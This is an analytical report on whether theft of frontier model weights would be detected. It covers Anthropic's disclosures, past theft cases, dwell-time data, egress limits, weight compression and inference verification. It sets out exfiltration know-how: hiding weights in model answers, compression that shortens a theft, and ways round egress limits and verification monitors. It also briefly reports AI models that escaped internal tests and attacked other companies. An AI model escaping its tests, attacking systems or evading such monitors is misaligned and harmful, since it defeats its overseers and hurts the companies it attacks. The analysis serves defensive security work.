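The critic later understood Anthropic to be claiming instead that none of its data centre providers could extract the weights, even with high-level executive support. The critic agreed that this would meet the standard but remained sceptical because Anthropic couldn't reveal how it had achieved this. Anthropic's secrecy is reasonable, since a public description of the defences could help an attacker.

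These replies lead to different safety cases. If partner staff are out of scope, Anthropic's compliance is no evidence that they can't take the weights. If they are in scope and the defences work, there is an argument that they can't, but only people with confidential access can check it. Anthropic does require partners to have equivalent controls, such as audit logs and protection against insider threats. That gives some reassurance about ordinary staff, but less about a plan backed by the executives who run those controls. The February report defines sophisticated insiders in much the same words as before and doesn't say whose employees they are.

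In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an access key. For about two weeks, they could use it to reach models Anthropic had not intended them to access, including the restricted Mythos Preview. rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody had accessed the weights.

### Redacted or absent?

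Some of the missing arguments may exist in confidential versions of these reports. In February, Anthropic removed the whole section after its summary of weight security and the whole appendix before its list of security controls. It also removed one of the eight routes to a weapon, a note on the widely available stolen copy, and a note on the rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights. In August, according to rud.is, it redacted caveats on six of its ten listed controls without saying which six, so readers can't tell whether the caveats are trivial.

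Readers can't tell from a redaction whether Anthropic wrote an argument about unnoticed theft. Outside reviewers could check the redacted text without publishing the details. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, but the weight security argument is in a different section. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an external review of the August report, but thezvi reports that it didn't.

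The published reasoning also has omissions. Anthropic publishes its conclusion about known weapons and its reasons, which include the difficulty of theft but no estimate of its probability. A confidential appendix might contain an estimate, but the public can't use it to judge the rating.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set out what each company should do when a model reaches a certain level of ability. OpenAI required a set standard of security controls for any model with "High" capability in a category such as biology. At the next level, "Critical", it would halt development until it had specified adequate controls. Google DeepMind recommended a security level from RAND's scale for each dangerous capability.

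Both frameworks therefore made weight security a condition for handling dangerous models. Google DeepMind's use of RAND's levels lets readers look up which attackers each level doesn't cover. But a framework sets a security target, and a safety case also needs evidence that the company has met it.

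## How long have real thefts gone unnoticed, and how did they come to light?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly known case of an intruder or employee stealing model weights that a leading developer was keeping to itself. The available evidence comes from thefts of other secrets, two leaks of weights that developers had already shared with outsiders, and statistics on ordinary break-ins.

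| Case | What the thief got | How long it went unnoticed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | A way into customers' networks, then emails, documents and hacking tools | About 15 months from the first break-in | FireEye, a customer |
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | More than 500 files on AI chips and data-centre software | About 19 months from the first upload | Google, after hearing of a pitch to investors |
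| OpenAI, early 2023 | Design details from a staff forum | Unreported; the public learned 15 months after the staff | Apparently OpenAI |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Model weights | Almost no time once the copy was online | Internet users |
| A Mistral model, 2024 | Compressed model weights | Days once the copy was online; unknown before that | Internet users |

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells software that companies and governments use to manage their networks. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence officers were inside its systems by September 2019. From March 2020 they sent a back door to up to 18,000 customers through the company's software updates, and then broke further into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

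FireEye, a security company that used SolarWinds software, found the back door in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. SolarWinds had not discovered the breach. The US Justice Department had noticed suspicious traffic from one of its SolarWinds servers about six months earlier, but nobody worked out what it meant.

These hackers belong to a class of attacker that Anthropic's security standard excludes. They were caught because, through bad luck or greed, they robbed a company whose business is catching intruders. If they had wanted only one file from SolarWinds, they could have taken it in 2019 and left.

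### Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. Google logged certain transfers out of its network, and software and human analysts checked access records for signs of misuse. Ding evaded these checks by pasting the contents of files into the notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those.

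On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google detected this upload but still missed the main theft. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the 500 earlier files. According to the summary of trial evidence in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning. That must have been after he signed the statement.

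Google did not investigate further until 29 December, three days after Ding gave notice, when it learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It then searched his network history and found the old uploads. Security footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China. The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before Ding was booked to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

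The evidence had been in Google's logs for 19 months, but nobody had a reason to look for it until Ding tried to raise money. His job gave him authorised access to what he stole, so he is roughly the kind of insider that Anthropic leaves out of its standard. None of the trade secrets in the case were model weights.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge upheld the trade-secret convictions but threw out the espionage ones for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge then sentenced him to a year in prison less a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for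 stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company houses and builds its AI, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* report republished by The Star.

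OpenAI told its staff and board about the break-in in April 2023. According to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, executives told nobody else because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they believed the hacker was a private individual without links to a foreign government. The public found out in July 2024, after two people spoke to the newspaper. Neither report gives the time between the break-in and its discovery.

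For those 15 months, outsiders knew of no such intrusion at OpenAI. Similarly, the lack of any publicly known theft of a leading developer's weights doesn't show that no developer has discovered one, since a developer might have kept quiet.

### The leaks that announced themselves

Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, somebody posted a link to download them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers closely resembled those of models from the French developer Mistral. Within days, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

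In both cases, people found the copy online and reported it, so the short times in the table start at publication. The leaker had held the Mistral copy for an undisclosed time before then. If the leaker had kept it on a private machine, Mistral might never have learned about it.

This makes the known cases a biased sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thieves steal ten sets of weights. Two thieves publish their copies, and people find both within days. The other eight keep theirs private, and developers discover one of those thefts. The public would then know of three thefts and be unaware of seven. Because two of the three known thefts involved publication, people could easily overestimate how often stolen weights turn up on the internet. An intelligence service is very unlikely to publish, so the thieves most capable of taking well-defended weights are also the least likely to appear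 in the record.

### How long intruders usually stay hidden

Security firms measure dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and detection. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated during 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

That figure is less reassuring when broken down by type of intruder. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who become insiders by taking remote jobs under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a back door that hides on equipment unable to run the usual security software, averaged 393 days.

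The overall median is lower partly because some criminals want their victims to know about the breach. Across all the investigations, 52% of victims first found the evidence themselves, 34% heard from an outside body and 14% heard from the attacker. In ransomware cases, where criminals demand payment, 44% heard from the attacker. Someone who wants to use stolen weights in private has no reason to tell the victim. Excluding victims who heard from the attacker, about 40% learned of the breach from an outside body.

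In the example safety case for misuse, the developer had about three months before a universal jailbreak pushed the risk past the threshold. If a spy copied the weights as soon as they broke in and let novices use them immediately, the risk would cross the threshold before half of such intrusions were discovered, since the median time to discovery is 122 days. Spies are unlikely to share a stolen model this way, but a criminal who had learned to hide as well as a spy might.

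These figures also leave out every intrusion that nobody found, because a dwell time has no end until somebody discovers the intruder. If u is the share of intrusions that are never found, the median for all intrusions is the time by which a fraction

q = 0.5 / (1 − u)

of the discovered ones had come to light. With u at 30%, q is about 71%, so the true median lies well into the slow end of the published distribution. With u at 50% or more, there is no finite median at all, because the typical intrusion is never found. Nobody knows u. An intrusion that began in 2025 and lasts for three years will also be missing from the figures until 2028, and Mandiant counts only the cases it investigated.

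Finding the intruder doesn't always reveal the theft. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so when an intruder has gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days, they can't tell how the intruder got in or how far the intrusion went. Some attackers also wipe the logs. Google's logs went back further in Ding's case. When it searched his history, the last of his original uploads was 241 days old. With a 90-day limit, it would probably have found only the December files, which he had already explained away.

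### Distillation is a different problem

Much of the news about stolen AI models concerns distillation, which means training one model, usually a less capable one, on another model's answers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). The agencies say the companies sent millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through ordinary APIs, cloud providers, resellers that hide the customer's details, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations".

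Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), covering a memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, explains that these campaigns involve querying a model millions of times to build a training set. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) covers the same memo but makes the campaigns sound like burglary, describing foreign groups as cracking into American networks to extract frontier models.

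| | Distillation | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the other party gets | Answers, with which it trains a model of its own | The original model |
| Abilities of the result | Below the original's full range, according to Kratsios | The same as the original's |
| Do requests pass through the developer's filters? | Yes, while the answers are being collected | No |
| What the developer can watch | Accounts, payments and traffic | Only its own security systems, around the time of the theft |

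The agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than their price suggests. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which makes the data less useful, but none of these measures works against a stolen copy.

Distillation can still undermine a safety case because, as Kratsios also warned, it lets a rival build a similar model without the original's protections. But the developer has a reasonable chance of detecting it. Working out who did what is harder, and the advisory appears to contain at least one mistake. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI and Anthropic released them later in 2025.

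The advisory's summary doesn't accuse any of the six companies of taking weights. A company that had Claude's weights would have little need to collect millions of its answers, so the campaigns are some evidence that these companies didn't have them. The campaigns are very weak evidence about whether an intelligence service has the weights, because it could steal them and share them with nobody.

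The incidents of July 2026, in which AI models got out of internal tests and attacked other companies, also differ from weight theft, because a model can attack another company over a network while its weights stay where they are. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and that OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried it out. The victim announced the attack before the developer did, which should still concern anyone relying on a developer's monitoring.

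### How far these cases apply to weights

Weights should be harder to steal unnoticed than the secrets in most of these cases. Ding took documents, which look like ordinary office traffic once they are PDFs, while terabytes of weights are much more conspicuous. Developers also keep weights in fewer places than documents or email, so they can monitor those storage systems and inference servers more closely than every employee's laptop.

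Other differences favour the thief. A spy in an email system stays to read new messages, and every extra day is another chance to get caught. Someone stealing weights needs only one complete copy and can then leave, perhaps before anybody notices the intrusion. The thief can also shrink the copy, as the leak of a compressed Mistral model illustrates.

Even with a limited number of machines, a developer may not see everything that happens on them. Mandiant reports that attackers have cloned whole virtual disks, the files that hold the contents of simulated computers, through the underlying storage. The security software on those computers had nothing to detect, because the attackers never logged in to them. In Mandiant's example, the attackers stole databases of user accounts, but a developer that stores weights on virtual disks should consider that they could be stolen the same way.

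No one can calculate from this record how often a developer would notice the theft of its weights. That would require a count of all such thefts, including the undetected ones, and there isn't even one confirmed case. The cases do show that a large, competent company may not notice a theft. Google has one of the strongest security teams in the industry, and it questioned Ding about one set of uploads without finding the other.

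A developer can get more direct evidence by testing itself. Mandiant recommends that companies have red teams imitate real attackers and measure how long the security staff take to detect and respond. For weights, the red team could try to copy a dummy file of the same size off the servers that hold them, without warning the security staff.

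## Can limits on outgoing data expose a theft in progress?

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, whereas a page of text takes up about three kilobytes. RAND contrasts the weights with the model's architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to memorize. An egress limit caps how much data may leave a system in a given time, so weights this large take longer to copy out over a network. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, a 3.6-terabyte model would take almost ten years to leave a server.

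*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) considers a service with 100 million daily users whose model has 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, or 3.6 terabytes. If each user receives ten pages of text a day, the service sends out 3 terabytes of text daily, so its ordinary traffic exceeds the size of the model in less than two days. A limit on the whole service has to allow the traffic customers need, and a small share of that would be enough for a patient thief. Limits on individual servers are tighter, since a thief inside one of a thousand identical servers could use at most a thousandth of the traffic.

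### Four ways to raise an alarm

A limit on outgoing data raises an alarm only if the thief tries to exceed it. Security software can then block the transfer and alert staff. A thief who stays under the limit triggers no alarm but takes longer to finish, which gives other controls more chances to detect the intrusion. How much the limit helps against a careful thief therefore depends on how good those other controls are.

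Traffic inspection checks what leaves as well as how much. Brown and colleagues note that this is easier on an inference server than on an office network, because the server does one job and sends its answers in a few standard formats. A raw block of weights wouldn't match any of them. For its fourth security level, SL4, RAND recommends that a developer define the few kinds of communication it understands and investigate everything else. Inspection is weaker against data disguised as ordinary answers. The load on these servers also varies a lot, which can mask a thief's activity.

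Access logs record who or what opened the weights, so they can trigger an alarm before any data leaves. They work best when legitimate access is rare. Anthropic requires employees who want access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Any access without a matching approval should stand out. An intruder may try to erase the record, so RAND recommends logs that nobody can edit and, at SL4, hardware that lets log data flow in only one direction.

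A decoy file, or honeypot, is bait, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee uses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open the file, so almost any access to it is worth investigating. But a thief who already knows where the real weights are may never open the decoy. RAND recommends decoys for SL3, although many of the experts it consulted think they don't work. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used honeypots, but did not say whether any of them imitate weights.

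RAND's experts also disagreed about egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and barely noticeable to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

### What Anthropic has said about its limits

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress limits on the systems that hold its weights. Most of its other new controls followed practices common at security-conscious companies, but it described this one as more unusual and experimental. It planned to lower the limits until even an attacker who had already compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights out before being detected. Anthropic expected to reach that point "over time", so the limits weren't yet tight enough when it released Claude Opus 4. Setting them had already been useful, though, because it required the company to find out how data was leaving its systems.

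By February 2026 Anthropic no longer called the limits preliminary. It said they made the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable", a weaker claim than the 2025 aim. It didn't publish the permitted rate, the time a theft would take or the chance of detecting one. The limits were still on Anthropic's list of controls in August, according to rud.is, but they may be among the six whose caveats the company redacted.

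Anthropic also said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep its weights on networks with no outside connection. In May 2026 it wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it doubted this was feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into such environments soon. It had done less on the physical security these environments need. It had also built a prototype of inference verification, which checks the models' answers themselves. The public roadmap gives no egress rate either, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft from Anthropic would take.

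### How long a slow theft would take

Brown and colleagues provide a formula for that calculation. They assume that a thief has already broken into the servers and can read the weights, but must hide the stolen data in the answers that the servers send to users. The thief controls some of the accounts that receive those answers. The number of days needed is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

and the chance of finishing before the developer notices is

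(1 − p)^T.

The symbols, with the values that Brown and colleagues assume for a model like GPT-4, are:

- M, the size of the model: 2.88 × 10¹³ bits.
- c, the fraction of that size left after compression: 1/32.
- E, the data sent to each user per day: 240,000 bits for ten pages of text.
- N, the number of accounts the thief uses each day: at most 200,000, or 0.2% of users, because they assume the developer would easily notice more.
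- s, the fraction of the outgoing bits that can carry hidden data: at most 0.1.
- p, the chance that the developer detects the thief on a given day: 0.001.

Without compression, c is 1, and a theft through text answers takes

T = 2.88 × 10¹³ / (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1) = 6,000 days,

or more than 16 years. The chance of escaping notice for that long is 0.999^6000, about 0.2%. With 32-fold compression the theft takes 188 days, and the chance rises to about 83%.

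The result also depends on what the service sends its users. The table applies the formula to the four usage patterns that Brown and colleagues consider. They describe the last one as hypothetical.

| What each user receives per day | Time, uncompressed | Chance of escaping notice | Time, compressed | Chance of escaping notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
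| Text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 4 days | 99.6% |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 99.4% | 4 hours | Over 99.9% |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | Over 99.9% | 7 minutes | Over 99.9% |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the shortest times shouldn't be taken literally. Brown and colleagues summarise their result as a cut from months to days. That matches the row with images, but for text alone the cut is from years to months.

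One image a day multiplies the outgoing data by 51, which helps the thief more than 32-fold compression does. To limit this, Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model from the machines that assemble images, voice and text for the user, so the servers holding its weights need to send out only text. The image generator's weights would still be on a machine with a fast connection. They also discuss a proposal by Greenblatt (2024) to limit uploads to the minimum customers need and to compress the model's answers, which would lower that minimum.

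The 83% is the chance that the thief finishes copying the weights before anyone notices, so the developer might still discover the theft later. An alarm at that point would help the developer respond, but it would come too late to keep the weights secret.

### How far can a thief compress the weights?

Developers already run models at two- or fourfold compression, but they need the compressed model to answer quickly. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. To test how much damage retraining can repair, Brown and colleagues compressed two small open models from the Qwen2 family, retrained them, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Random guessing scores about 25%.

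| Model | Bits per weight | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 | None | 56.5% | |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% | 1.0 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% | 1.6 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% | 8.1 |
| 7 billion weights | 16 | None | 70.5% | |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% | 5.0 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% | 9.3 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% | 22.0 |

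The smaller model gave the best result, losing only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is about 14. Repairing the compressed model took 1 billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of what the original model needed. A model with random weights scored no better than chance after the same training, so the ability came from the compressed copy.

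The larger model did much worse, possibly because its repair used only 50 million tokens. At the two milder settings, its scores were within a point of those from AQLM, an existing compression method. The new method clearly beat AQLM only at the strongest setting, where the model had lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

The time estimates assume 32-fold compression, or half a bit per weight, which is more compression than was used in any of these exam results. Applying that ratio to a frontier model with 1.8 trillion weights is an extrapolation, since such a model is more than 250 times the size of the larger test model. Some evidence suggests that large models compress better. When Brown and colleagues compressed a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights to 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction, the compressed model stayed numerically close to the original, but they lacked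 the resources to fully test its answers. MMLU is also weak evidence about whether a repaired copy could still do long, difficult tasks such as hacking, which matter most in a safety case.

Developers can make their weights harder to compress, but not by much. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression and made it 3–10% harder to compress. If that means 3–10% more data to move, the 188 days become 193 to 206. They also tested repeatedly rearranging the weights so that pieces taken at different times don't fit together, but found that an attacker could largely undo this. They were more optimistic about hidden marks that identify a stolen copy, but those don't help detect a theft in progress.

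Even moderate compression greatly weakens a limit on outgoing data. For SL4, RAND suggests that hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth, should limit all outgoing data each year to about 5% of the size of the weights. A full copy would then take 20 years, but a 14-fold compressed copy would take 17 months and a 32-fold compressed copy seven and a half months. RAND partly anticipated this in 2024, when it advised developers to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. It also warned that in models built from many partly separate sections, a quarter of the weights might be dangerous on their own. The formula doesn't account for this, because Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a complete one.

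Quotas on individual accounts need a separate limit on the total, because together they can allow more output than a developer intends. For researchers who need to run their own code on the weights at SL3, RAND suggests capping the total output at 1% of the weights' size per year. Its example then gives each researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, with a maximum of 50 accounts. Someone who controlled all 50 could take out 600 gigabytes in a year, which is 60% of a one-terabyte model. With 32-fold compression, they could take the whole model in about 19 days.

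### The assumed chance of detection

Most of the probabilities in Brown and colleagues' analysis depend heavily on p, the assumed chance of detecting a thief on any given day. They set p at 0.1% because they expect a thief to adjust their activity to keep the risk low, and they call the value highly situational. At that rate, a thief has an even chance of going unnoticed for almost two years.

As a rough comparison, the median time to discover espionage in Mandiant's investigations was 122 days, which corresponds to a p of about 0.57% a day. With that value, the chance of escaping notice for 188 days falls from 83% to about 34%. That p is probably too high, because Mandiant's median leaves out intrusions that nobody found. The four-day theft would still have a 98% chance of escaping notice. To have an even chance of catching it, the developer would need a p of about 17% a day.

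The formula also keeps p the same however much data the thief sends each day, a limitation that Brown and colleagues acknowledge. Sending more data should make an alarm more likely, yet the formula implies that a thief should always send data as fast as possible, since a shorter theft leaves fewer days on which to be caught. If p were instead proportional to the amount sent each day, doubling the speed would double p and halve T. For small values of p, the chance of escaping notice would then depend almost entirely on the total amount of data, M × c, rather than on the speed. Compression would still help the thief, but the table's very high chances of escaping notice for fast thefts would be unjustified.

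The estimate also leaves out other chances to catch the thief. It starts after the break-in, which might itself raise an alarm, and it does not count the computing needed to compress the weights on the developer's servers, which staff might notice.

If a developer knew p, it could work out how strict its limit should be. To have a 95% chance of noticing a theft before the copy is complete, it needs the theft to last at least

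T = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

days. With p at 0.1%, that is about 3,000 days. For the compressed model in the example, the developer would have to hold the thief to 38 megabytes of hidden data a day, compared with the 600 megabytes available in the text-only case. With p at 1%, about 300 days would be enough and the limit could be 380 megabytes. A developer can therefore make up for a looser limit with better detection, as long as it has evidence for the detection rate it claims.

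That evidence is hard to collect. RAND recommends automated and manual test thefts at SL4, but if p, the daily chance of detection, is 0.1%, testers would wait 1,000 days on average for one detection. Such tests can quickly show that detection is good, but they need many attempts or a lot of time to distinguish a poor detection rate from a very poor one.

### Thefts that avoid the limited network

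RAND lists 38 attack vectors, methods that could help someone steal weights, in nine categories. It found evidence that most of these methods have been used successfully in real attacks. RAND doesn't assess limits on outgoing data against each category, but its descriptions make it possible to sort the categories roughly by how well such limits would work against them.

| Category | Number of vectors | Does an egress limit apply? |
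|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Yes, if the copy leaves through the limited network |
| Compromising passwords and other credentials | 4 | Yes, unless the credentials let the thief change the limit |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Yes, with the same exception |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Not to a copy kept somewhere else |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Partly; some use only the model's ordinary answers |
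| Unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps | 3 | Not if the thief taps a connection inside the limit |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Not to a storage device that someone carries out |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Not if the supplier has a copy or controls the limit |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion | 5 | Not if the recruited person can carry out a copy |

The limit applies fairly directly to only 12 of the 38 vectors. The share of thefts it applies to may differ, because some methods are far more common than others and a thief may combine several. For example, someone who bribes an employee for a password may still have to send the weights over the network.

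Backups and forgotten copies are a particular problem because they may be stored where the limit doesn't apply. RAND mentions files left over from training and temporary copies that a researcher never deleted. Large files can also leak by accident. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations, because an access token granted more permissions than intended. That is about ten times the size of the model in Brown and colleagues' example. RAND recommends keeping weights in a few centrally managed places, and Anthropic says it has technical controls that prevent anyone from writing them to cloud storage outside its protected area.

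Someone with physical access can copy the weights to a portable drive or remove the equipment that holds them. Brown and colleagues exclude such insiders from their calculation. RAND cites a break-in at a Chicago data centre, the fourth there in two years, in which attackers incapacitated a guard and stole servers. Staff would notice missing servers but might not notice a copied drive. In October 2026 Anthropic added physical security to its goals as it expanded its own data centres.

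When a model runs in a partner's data centre, the developer depends on the partner's security. In the dispute over whether partner staff count as insiders, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its computing provider. The provider's staff may control the storage and network equipment underneath the developer's software, in which case they could copy data without it passing through the developer's limit. A compromised supplier of network software, as SolarWinds was, could cause a similar problem if the developer relies on that software to report how much data is leaving.

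Developers also have to move weights for legitimate reasons, such as setting up a new data centre, so a strict limit needs exceptions. An insider who can get an exception approved, or an intruder who takes over that insider's account, could send out a full copy at high speed as an authorised transfer. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each new copy. In 2025 Anthropic said it still had work to do to reduce the exceptions to its controls and the ways of bypassing them.

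Even a completely isolated network needs testing. Operators of many classified networks, which are supposed to have no connection to the internet, run automated tests that try to send data out. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred on such networks about 300 times a year.

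## Can checking a model's outputs expose a slow leak?

An inference server has to send answers to users, even if the developer cuts off almost all its other connections. Someone who controls the server can hide data in those answers, because there are usually several reasonable choices for the next word, and which one is used can carry information. The developer can limit how much text goes out, but can't stop it without ending the service.

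The developer's one advantage is that it knows exactly which model and software should have produced each answer, so it can repeat the calculation on a machine it trusts and look for differences. This technique is called inference verification, and Anthropic has prototyped it. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored the three main papers on it.

### How the check works

Language models choose their words partly at random. The model gives every possible next token a score, the software adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest total wins:

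chosen token = the token i with the largest ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is the random number for that token, and T is the temperature, which sets how much the randomness matters. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token an honest server should have chosen.

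Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*, build their system on this:

1. The developer logs each prompt and answer, along with the seed and the versions of the model and software.
2. A separate verification server picks some of the logged answers at random and runs them through a trusted copy of the model with the same seeds.
3. It compares each token in the answer with the token that the trusted copy would have chosen.
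4. The security team investigates if the differences exceed a set threshold.

The verification server takes the answer the user received and calculates, at each position, which token should have come next given the text before it. It doesn't write a new answer, because one different token would change everything after it. The server can check the whole answer in one pass, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than writing it.

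The developer doesn't need to check every answer. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. To be equally sure of including at least 100, the developer needs to sample about 12,460. Recognising that a sampled answer carries hidden data is harder than getting one into the sample.

### Why honest answers don't match exactly

Computers round numbers off, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Suppose "mat" has a total of 8.001 on the inference server and "rug" has 8.000. A rounding difference of 0.002 on the verification server could put "rug" ahead, and the two servers' outputs would differ even though nobody had done anything wrong.

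*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three candidates. The method scores each token by how far its total falls below the highest total on the trusted machine. A match scores zero, a near-tie scores slightly more, and a token that rounding can't plausibly explain scores much more.

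Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on faulty or dishonest services, not on stolen weights. Within 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a version compressed to four bits per weight. It did less well on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights. After allowing for normal differences between two types of chip, the standard score could no longer reliably detect the smallest changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It could detect them reliably when both machines had the same hardware and software.

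Ordinary monitoring can miss much larger changes than these. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that kept a model from choosing the most likely tokens. It went undetected for weeks, even though some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply. Inference verification should catch such bugs too, which gives developers a reason to use it beyond detecting theft, but also means that an alarm may come from a bug rather than a leak.

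### How much can a thief leak without being flagged?

Rinberg and colleagues divide leaks by speed. A fast leak ends before anyone can intervene, as when 10,000 compromised servers each send a ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate leak takes days or weeks, so staff have time to respond if they notice it. A slow leak takes months or years, by which time the model may be obsolete. Verification is meant to make a thief choose between leaking quickly, with a high risk of detection, and leaking so slowly that the copy loses its value.

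That reasoning works better for commercial value than for safety. A model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become harmless when a better model comes out, so a safety case can't treat a leak as unimportant just because it takes two years.

Rinberg and colleagues calculate a limit on how fast weights could leak, however the thief encodes them. At each position, the verification server accepts only tokens that could result from normal rounding. If it accepts n tokens, the choice between them can carry at most log₂ n bits, which is zero bits for one token and one bit for two.

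On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit came to less than 0.5% of what the answers could carry if the thief were free to send any token at all. That is a slowdown of more than 200 times. In their example, a service sends out as much data each day as a one-terabyte model contains, and the theft takes more than 200 days instead of one. (They give the traffic as "1000Gb", which strictly means gigabits, but the sum only works in gigabytes.)

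The 200-fold figure overstates the slowdown because it assumes a thief who sends arbitrary tokens, which would produce gibberish that anyone could spot. The more careful thief in Brown and colleagues' estimates hides data in at most a tenth of the text, or about 3.2 bits per token at four characters per token. Rinberg and colleagues' limit is about 0.08 bits per token, which would slow this thief about 40-fold. That would still lengthen the 188-day theft of a compressed model to about 20 years.

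The measurement also used ordinary prompts. In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) found 146- to 254-fold slowdowns on such prompts across six models, but only 60- to 118-fold slowdowns when the attacker controls the prompts. A developer with a public service can't stop attackers from writing prompts, so its safety case should use the lower range.

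### The problem of false alarms

Rinberg and colleagues give two different per-token false-positive rates for the same result. The abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. If false flags are independent, an honest answer of 500 tokens has a 99% chance of containing at least one at the higher rate, and a 5% chance at the lower rate.

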